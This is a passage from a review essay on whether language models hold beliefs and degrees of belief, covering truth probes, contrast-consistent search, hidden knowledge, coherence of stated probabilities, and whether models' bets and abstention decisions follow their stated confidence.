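| Companies | Other topics, no negations | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences about companies | Other topics, no negations | 43–56% |
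| Negated sentences about companies | All topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated fact right about as often as it got the original wrong, which is less than 20% of the time. The probes scored 37–41%, so the negation had some effect, but they still misclassified most of the sentences. After extra training, they did little better than chance on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", even though they had by then seen the label for "The earth orbits the sun" and hundreds of examples of how negation changes the truth of a sentence about a company.

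A probe learns whatever separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and so labels a cow on a beach as a camel. If the training sentences contain no negations, they cannot distinguish a probe that detects "true" from one that detects "true and contains no negation". Adding negated sentences fixes this, but "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks" are harder to rule out, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and those are mostly sentences that textbooks assert and people believe. A probe would be most useful on sentences that have no agreed label, such as "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase".

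Poor results on unfamiliar sentences could come from the probe or from the model. To separate the two, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on altered sentences and tested them on sentences altered in the same way. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models, and altered sentences by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them into Yoda's word order. On simple true-or-false sentences, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, meaning that a true sentence almost always got a higher score than a false one. AUROC fell as the text became less like ordinary text. Since the probes had trained on the same kind of text, this suggests that the model's own separation of true from false had weakened. P(True), which asks the model to judge the sentence, deteriorated faster than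 either kind of probe, so sensitivity to wording is not a reason to prefer asking the model over probing it.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels by relying on the fact that a sentence and its denial cannot both be true. In their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), the researcher writes out yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and records the model's activation vector for each version. The most obvious difference between the "Yes" and "No" sets of vectors comes from the answer word itself. To remove it, the researcher subtracts from each vector the average of its own set.

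A probe then gives the "Yes" version a score p⁺ and the "No" version a score p⁻. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its denial should. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes pairs in which neither score is close to 0. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The confidence loss would not work by itself either, because a probe could reduce it to zero by scoring both versions 0. The consistency loss penalizes this, since it would be 1 for that pair.

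Neither term in the CCS loss depends on the right answer, and the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages cover five models, because a sixth had already been trained on most of the datasets. Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, which put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A good measure of belief should be similarly stable when a prompt changes a model's answers without providing any evidence.

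Levinstein and Herrmann again tested the method on LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations. The probes' loss was close to zero (0.003–0.013), but their accuracy was only 50–57%. At two of the three layers, the average score was 0.97 or more for sentences without a negation and less than 0.04 for sentences with one. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to produce two confident scores that add up to 1 for every pair, and the loss rewards nothing else. They could still detect it after the averages were subtracted, which should have removed this grammatical difference.

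A better way of adjusting the vectors might fix this. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that truth is only one of many features that flip when a sentence is negated. Let P be any property of a sentence x, such as being commonly believed. The rules of probability guarantee that

Pr(x is true and P) + Pr(x is false or not P) = 1

A probe can therefore be perfectly consistent while picking out what is "true and commonly believed", what most people believe, or what is true in some fictional world. Consistency alone cannot single out truth, let alone what the model believes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises a related difficulty. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two sets of vectors, and CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be.

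### Whose confidence does the score measure?

Even when a CCS probe has found the right feature, its score shows at most whether the model favors a sentence or its negation, not the model's credence. Suppose the model's credence in a sentence is 0.60. Scores of 0.60 for the sentence and 0.40 for its negation have a loss of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the scores to the extremes however unsure the model is.

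Probes trained with labels don't have this defect, because researchers can train them with a strictly proper scoring rule. But the rule measures how well the probe's outputs match the labels, and the language model isn't trained on that score. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose only source on the stock market is an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle says a stock will rise, the forecaster predicts it will fall. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are the opposite of what he believes.

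Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 in the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and its activations also mark this as a claim that people often get wrong. A probe trained on correct labels can use that mark to give the sentence a low score despite the model's high credence. This would make the probe more accurate about geography but less accurate about what the model believes. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe would reveal a model's false beliefs.

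Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trace part of the problem to the labels. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labelled false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may neither believe nor disbelieve it, and a true-or-false probe cannot represent that. A score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe cannot separate the activations.

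A probe called sAwMIL adds a third option, "neither", to "true" and "false". The sentences in its dataset are about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some contain invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and are labelled "neither" because no model could have learned anything about Staakess. The probe uses the vectors for every token in a sentence instead of only the last. It combines the outputs of three classifiers, one for each label, into three probabilities. A further step, conformal prediction, turns these into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as nine times in ten.

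Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested six methods on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The true-or-false probes often classified sentences about invented places as true or false with high confidence. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one label, as when Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" too often. The new probe outperformed the other methods on topics outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth is not the same as a high score for falsehood.

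This is an improvement, but the score still isn't a credence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as insufficient support for both the sentence and its denial. If the threshold were 0.80, a sentence with a credence of 0.70 would count as "neither", just like a sentence about Staakess, even though the model treats it as more likely true than false. The "neither" sentences in their tests also all have invented names, so a probe might do well on them by recognizing unfamiliar names. They acknowledge that these sentences need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know. Conformal prediction's guarantee also applies to the experimenter's labels rather than the model's beliefs.

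### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

If accuracy and consistency are each too weak a test, a combination of tests might do better. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores mostly match the facts on questions where the model should know the answer |
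| Coherence | The scores roughly obey logic and probability, and survive rewording |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to produce its output |

Azaria and Mitchell's probes had high accuracy, but their scores were incoherent when sentences contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes gave a sentence and its negation scores that added up to almost exactly 1, as coherence requires, but their accuracy was close to chance.

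The condition of use requires the model to act on the representation, unlike the uncle, who buys and sells on his own predictions and never on the forecaster's. Researchers can test for this by steering, which means changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing what the model does. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

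Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a test of this kind on all 16 models. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "The city of Riga is in", shifted its activations, and measured whether the probability of the correct ending changed more than that of a random one. On a standardized scale, the effect was 0.439 for their own probe and 0.155 for a probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences. A third probe, TTPD, which accounts separately for truth and for whether a sentence is negated, had an effect of 0.411. But TTPD did poorly on topics it had not been trained on, so it does well on use and badly on uniformity.

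The most favourable results come from Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, who tested linear probes against all four conditions. They placed probes on the main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, steering reliably changed their behaviour, and coherence was moderate. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, and the results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

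Their finding on uniformity seems to conflict with *LLMs Know More than They Show*, which reports that probes trained to detect a model's errors do not carry over from one dataset to another. The training data may explain much of the difference. A probe trained on only one kind of sentence can rely on that kind's peculiarities, as the negation tests showed, and varied data makes this harder.

Together, these studies make a reasonable case that large models represent something close to truth and use it. The case that they represent degrees of belief is weaker. Credences should be coherent, and Mendozza and Søgaard's results show only moderate coherence. Steering shows that a representation affects the output, but a higher credence should also have a larger effect, so a credence of 0.70 should affect the output more than one of 0.55 and less than one of 0.95. Researchers can check this from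 a model's decisions, without examining its activations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts a model's choices.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a model may favour "yes" while a probe on its activations favours "no". Azaria and Mitchell's title suggests the model is lying in such cases. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations. They compared probe outputs with the models' answers on three sets of questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models not trained as assistants.

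Liu and colleagues call it confabulation when a model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. They call it "deception" when both are confident and only the probe is right, using quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions. They call it heterogeneity when probes do better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others. Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets and common on CREAK, a set of factual claims written by crowdworkers, where the probes also made many errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on questions where the answer was uncertain.

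For GPT-J, the probe was 71.0% accurate on CREAK, and the model's answers were 50.4% accurate. On a set of science questions, the probe scored 88.6% and the answers 84.1%. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so the answers contained some information that the probe had missed. However, the probes had learned from many labelled examples, and the models had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, and less accurate by 1.7 on the third set. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from its training labels rather than from beliefs that the model's answers don't express.

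Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a study that is less open to this objection. They trained their probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the labels were likely to match something the model knew. For each question they took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and measured knowledge as

K = the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

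The study defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its token probabilities. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The activation-based probe was compared with the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and P(True) was always second. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than P(True)'s in relative terms, but the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A better prompt might narrow the gap.

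In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is a problem for measuring credence by sampling, which would put the model's credence in those answers at about zero. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* finds a milder form of this gap in token probabilities, where the correct answer is often among the likely candidates when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure. The gap also appears in larger models. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* used behavioural tests on models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5, and attributes many of their factual errors to a failure to recall stored facts.

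Hidden knowledge in this sense is about ranking, and a correct ranking can go with low scores. Gekhman and colleagues give the example of the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving this answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
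| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs correctly, and the probability of the answer ranks three correctly. But the probe gives "Volvo" a score of 0.080, and no answer reaches one half. The model answers "BMW" about three times in four. If the probe's scores were credences, the model's credence in that answer would be 0.024, making it a clear low-credence assertion. By P(True), its credence in the same answer is 0.941, so it believes what it says. The probe's more accurate ranking does not make 0.024 the better estimate of what the model believes.

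## Do elicited numbers behave like degrees of belief?

In the Volvo example, two methods gave very different figures for one model's credence in the same answer, and knowing the right answer did not show which figure was the credence. Researchers can also use a model's answers to check whether its figures behave as credences should. A person's credences should fit together under the rules of probability and guide her actions, and both can be tested in a model.

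### Coherence and evidence

A model's credences in a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, measured how often models miss that total. They had GPT-4o write claims it considered anywhere from 10% to 90% likely, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They then asked seven models for their confidence in each claim and in its negation, and averaged five replies to each question. They tested GPT-4o on 100 claims and the other models on 400.

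| Model | Total off by more than 5 points | More than 10 points | More than 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76.6% | 52.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 94.2% | 90.5% |
| Average of seven models | 85.6% | 72.1% | 64.0% |

Prompting the models to think step by step made almost no difference, with 64.6% of pairs still off by more than 15 points. Freedman and Toni also compared each claim with a more specific version, which has to be less likely. GPT-4o gave the specific version a lower probability in only 66% of pairs. Some of the remaining 34% were ties, which counted as failures. The models date from 2024, and the researchers ran the open ones in a compressed form, which may have made them worse.

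According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the stronger recent models are mostly coherent when all the questions come in one dialogue, but models often give incoherent answers when the questions come in separate conversations. If a model's earlier answer of 0.60 for a sentence is in its context, it can get 0.40 for the negation by subtraction, so coherence within a dialogue may show only that the model can do arithmetic. Separate conversations are a better test of whether the two numbers have a common source.

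Credences should also change by the right amount when evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the rule, which is easiest to state in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the sentence is true ÷ its probability if the sentence is false)

A credence of 0.30 that the station opened in 1874 means odds of 3 to 7. Suppose the user finds a newspaper notice that is four times as likely to exist if the station opened that year as if it did not. Multiplying the odds by four gives 12 to 7, a credence of 0.63.

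Without reasoning, the models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* did not update accurately, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the right answer. Larger and more capable base models make updates that are closer to Bayes' theorem than those of smaller ones, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. With some, the model's updates were nearly Bayesian. With others, it seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task.

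Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. Applying Bayes' theorem correctly can still produce an inaccurate credence if the probabilities put into it are wrong. If the newspaper notice is forty times as likely when the sentence is true as when it is false, the correct new credence is about 0.94. If a model gives a ratio of four instead, the theorem yields 0.63. A new credence of 0.90 would be inconsistent with the model's own ratio but closer to the correct value.

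Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' probabilities in medical cases were coherent, using the law of iterated expectation. Under this law, an overall probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities in each subgroup. Suppose a model assigns a patient a risk of 0.50 if her blood pressure is high and 0.10 if it isn't, and assigns a 0.40 chance that it is high. Her overall risk should then be 0.26, so an overall estimate of 0.20 would be inconsistent. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical baseline. Models that did well on this test did not necessarily make decisions that fit their stated probabilities.

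Incoherence therefore doesn't show that the numbers are unrelated to behaviour. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's stated probabilities break the same rules, and it is still useful to describe people as having beliefs. Finding out whether a model acts on its numbers requires a separate test.

### Bets on future events

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for their credences and then, in a separate conversation, had them bet. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open ones. Each had $100 of imaginary money and a market price m for "Yes", meaning that a ticket paying $1 if the event happens costs m dollars. A bettor with credence p who wants the highest expected winnings should put everything on "Yes" if p is above m and everything on "No" if p is below it. A more cautious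 bettor, whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, should stake the following fraction of her money on "Yes" when p is above m:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

A warm-up with a fair coin tested whether the models understood the task. If the market puts heads at 0.25, the first bettor should stake all $100 on heads and the cautious one a third, about $33. Six of the seven models chose the right side every time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got every stake exactly right. The seventh, Gemma 2 9B, chose the wrong side in two of four versions. A worked example in the cautious bettor's prompt wrongly gave a stake of $13.30 where the formula gives $40, so the choice of side is better evidence than the size of the stake.

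The main test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The models often bet against their own credences. The highest rate at which any model, in any version of the test, bet on the side its credence favoured was 79%, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. When the models were supposed to be cautious, most placed bets that were further from the ideal than staking nothing would have been.

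Each model mostly chose the same sides whether it was told to be cautious or to maximize its expected winnings, with a correlation of about 90%. The bets were therefore not random, but whatever guided them didn't match the elicited credences.

### The market price is evidence too

The comparison is flawed because the models saw the market price only when they bet. That price summarized the forecasts of at least 100 people. Someone with a credence of 0.60 who learns that a crowd of forecasters puts the probability at 0.45 has a good reason to lower her own. If she moves to 0.50, she should stake about $9 under the cautious rule instead of $27. A researcher who compares her bet with her original credence will record an error of $18, even though she applied the rule correctly to her new credence.

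The choice of side is harder to explain by deference to the market. Any compromise between 0.60 and 0.45 is still above 0.45, so someone who moves part of the way towards the market should still bet on "Yes". If she adopts the market's figure completely, she has no reason to prefer either side. Since the prompt required a bet, she would choose arbitrarily and match her original credence about half the time. Deference could therefore bring the match rate down towards 50%, but it doesn't explain why the GPT models fell below that. They may have had another tendency, such as favouring "No" or backing the likelier outcome whatever the price.

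The instructions also told the models to form their own estimate and warned them that the market might be wrong, which gave them less reason to defer to it. But an estimate formed at that point could differ from the original credence. In one version of the test, the original credence came from the probability of a single letter, "T" or "F", while the betting prompt let the model reason at length. The coin toss can't rule out either problem, because a fair coin has a 0.50 chance of landing heads whatever the ticket price. A cleaner experiment would show the market price in both conversations and ask for a credence in one and a bet in the other.

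### Searching for answers and standing by them

Pal and colleagues also ran two tests without a market. In one, they gave models 400 trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII approved for Christians in 1592. The models could either answer or call a search tool, which the prompt described as reliable. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

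There is no single right level of confidence at which to search or back down, so Pal and colleagues tested only whether models searched less, or kept their answers more often when challenged, as confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and scored the trend across the groups, with 1 meaning a steady change in the expected direction and 0 meaning no trend. In the search test, most scores were positive but well below 1, and some were close to 0. In the challenge test, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, against 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

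The scores depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 under challenge when they used token probabilities, which meant that it gave way mainly on the answers it was surest of. When they instead used agreement among 100 sampled answers, the same replies to the challenge scored 0.64, which indicates fairly sensible behavior.

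Averaged over the three open models and all four sets of questions, the challenge scores were 0.61 with sampling and 0.41 with token probabilities, which is another point in favour of sampling. Pal and colleagues also report an overall figure of 0.36 for stated confidence, but it comes from the betting and search tests, so it isn't comparable. They accept that the measures may account for some of the apparent gap between belief and action, and that the models may have no fixed confidence behind their behaviour.

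Scores based on order also have a weakness, because they ignore the size of the differences between groups. A model would score a perfect 1 if it stood by its answers 90% of the time in the lowest-confidence group and 0.1 percentage points more often in each group after that, even though its confidence would barely affect whether it stood by an answer.

### Do decisions reveal more than the stated number?

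Yamin and colleagues designed a test that doesn't require knowing what the model is trying to achieve. Suppose a model puts the risk of heart disease at 0.20 for each of 100 patients and, in separate conversations, diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 10 patients in each group turn out to have it, the diagnoses give no information beyond the stated risk. If 16 of the diagnosed patients and 4 of the others have it, the model used information about the patients in its diagnoses that it left out of the stated risk.

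A complete report of belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the report is known, the action should carry no further information about the outcome. A bold doctor and a timid one may act differently at a risk of 0.20, but this depends on their preferences and on chance, not on whether the patient is ill. The condition therefore holds for a very wide range of decision makers, including ones who choose partly at random.

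A model that reported random numbers and made random diagnoses would also pass, so Yamin and colleagues added the condition that, as the stated risk rises, choices should shift steadily towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. With three options (diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer), the condition applies to the overall mix of choices rather than to each option separately.

The cases came from four medical tasks. Two used real records, one to detect structural heart disease from electrocardiograms and the other to detect diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatrician had built for fever and crying. The researchers drew 200 cases for each task and put each case to the model five times. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

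All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of completeness. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated risk alone, and then from both the stated risk and the model's decision. The table gives the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error.

| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
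|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.9 | 6.3 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

The average reduction was 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues describe the gaps as small for the strongest models. This is fair for three of the tasks, but on heart disease even those models' decisions revealed a good deal more than their stated probabilities did.

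Choices shifted steadily in the right direction with the stated risk in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the data were compatible with either a steady shift or none, and only Llama on the fever task clearly shifted in the wrong direction. Yamin and colleagues also asked for the same probabilities while telling the models they would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reports. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed Llama's substantially more.

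A model that always reported half its real credence would pass both tests, because halving every number loses no information and leaves the order unchanged. If the model considered a patient 60% likely to be ill, it would report 30%, and an observer could attribute the resulting diagnosis to a cautious attitude to disease. To detect this kind of distortion, researchers have to tell the model what the payoffs are.

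### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, a model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease from details such as age, weight and blood pressure history. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would score higher.

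Each case came with 16 separate prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The researchers then tried to account for all 16 answers with one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no prompt, they assumed that

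logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

The constants α and β can differ from prompt to prompt, but β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio of α to β determines the switching point, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a larger β makes the switch sharper. With α = 2.77 and β = 4, the switching point is one third, and the model says "yes" 6% of the time when z is 0.20 and 94% of the time when z is 0.50. With α = 0.69 and β = 1, the switching point is the same, but the model says "yes" 33% and 67% of the time at those two values of z. The strongest models were closer to the first, sharper pattern.

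The test needs these restrictions because one number could encode any set of answers if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a second hidden number, and neither improved the predictions.

After fitting the constants on some cases, they made predictions for others. They inferred z from the three questions about likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, and from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower.

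For the best models, the single stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the full set of answers. If the full set gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. This supports simply asking for a number, at least with a strong model that can reason first.

### The same decision in three forms

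Twelve of the 13 decisions formed matched sets of three, which make it possible to check the scale of a model's numbers as well as their order. One set for kidney disease works like this:

| Form | What the prompt tells the model | When to say "yes" at a credence of p |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p ≥ 1/3 |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | 2p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, so p ≥ 1/3 |
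| Cost of errors | Missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient | 2p ≥ 1 − p, so p ≥ 1/3 |

A model with a credence of 0.40 should answer "yes" to all three. The bet gains 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 points on average, and the expected loss is 0.80 without screening and 0.60 with it. At a credence of 0.25, the model should answer "no" to all three. The bet loses 0.25 points on average, and the expected loss is 0.50 without screening and 0.75 with it. The other sets used ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which put the switching point at 20%, 10% and 5%.

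Weaker models showed framing effects, deciding differently depending on the form of the question. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act in the other two forms. Smolin and Wilder note that this isn't necessarily irrational, since it could reflect a dislike of risk. The effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Of the three models shown in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra had the switching points closest to the instructed ones.

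This addresses the problem of the model that reports half its credence. Such a model would accept the 2-to-1 bet once its real credence reached one third, when its reported probability was only one sixth. Smolin and Wilder measure the switching point against the reported probabilities, so they would detect the mismatch unless the model also acted on the false number.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that the weaker models can still be described as having degrees of belief, because their decisions in all three forms rise and fall with the same hidden number. But those beliefs may not be on a probability scale, and the number a weak model states may only roughly express them. Similarly, a person can consistently judge one of two candidates more likely to win without being able to give a good percentage.

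After fitting the relationship on two of the three forms, the researchers could also predict a strong model's decisions in the third. They could likewise predict its decisions in an area left out of the fitting. This would be hard if the model answered each type of question in its own unrelated way.

### Does stated confidence track truth or commitment?

A number that predicts a model's decisions could still be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well reported confidence predicts each. The experiment was modelled on studies of rats, which choose between two ports and then decide how long to wait for a reward. A language model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told of any later task. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a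 user or reply "I don't know".

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would keep or withdraw its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran measured both with AUROC. For commitment, this is the chance that an answer the model later keeps has a higher confidence than one it withdraws. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. Calibrated confidence from token probabilities showed no reliable difference. The pattern held for all types of model in the study, including four that reason before answering.

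We should expect some difference of this kind from any belief. If a model withdraws every answer with a confidence below 0.50, its confidence will predict its choices perfectly, even though some of the answers it keeps will be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that calibrated token probabilities could explain, using eight combinations of model and question set, all without reasoning. The remainder still predicted whether a model stood by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence for it.

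That remainder could also be mistaken belief. Suppose a model overrates its answers on familiar topics for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. It would state high confidence in those answers and stand by them, so the extra confidence would predict commitment but not correctness. The number would mislead a user who treats it as the chance that the answer is right, but that isn't evidence that the model doesn't believe what it reports. Kumaran says that an estimate can count as confidence without being well calibrated.

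The experiment gives good evidence that confidence and behaviour share an internal cause. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to withdraw, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withdrew its answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found, in four models, that stated confidence and calibrated token probabilities each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other.

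Models seem much worse at changing their behaviour when the stakes change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models 1 point for a correct answer, a penalty of λ points for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With confidence c, answering is worth c − (1 − c)λ points on average, so a model should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.50 at a penalty of 1 point, 0.91 at 10 points, and 0.99 at 100 points. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models still answered almost every question. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 at penalties of 10 or more, yet followed the threshold rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer hardly helped.

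Some of these failures were small. A model that states 95% and answers at a penalty of 100 points has broken the rule, but by only four percentage points. Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between stated confidence and the threshold, counting correct decisions as zero. GPT-4.1-mini followed the rule only 15% of the time on HLE but was off by an average of 0.06. GPT-5-nano was off by 0.37, which is too much to attribute to imprecise numbers. Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence themselves. This raised its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero, so the stated numbers were useful even though the model wasn't using them to decide when to answer.

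The two sets of results on abstention are compatible. With fixed instructions, models abstain more often when they are less confident, as Kumaran found, but they don't require more confidence before answering when the penalty for a wrong answer rises.

### Why the results conflict

Pal et al. and Wang et al. found large gaps between stated belief and action, while Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' decisions follow closely from a single number. The age of the models is part of the reason. Most of Pal et al.'s models came out in 2024, and none is as recent as GPT-5.6. Capability also matters even when the task is fixed, since Smolin and Wilder got much less consistent answers from weaker models than from stronger ones on the same prompts. But age and capability can't be the whole explanation, because Wang et al.'s models included Gemini 3 Flash, and Pal et al. found that the Gemini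 models were sometimes less consistent than much smaller ones.

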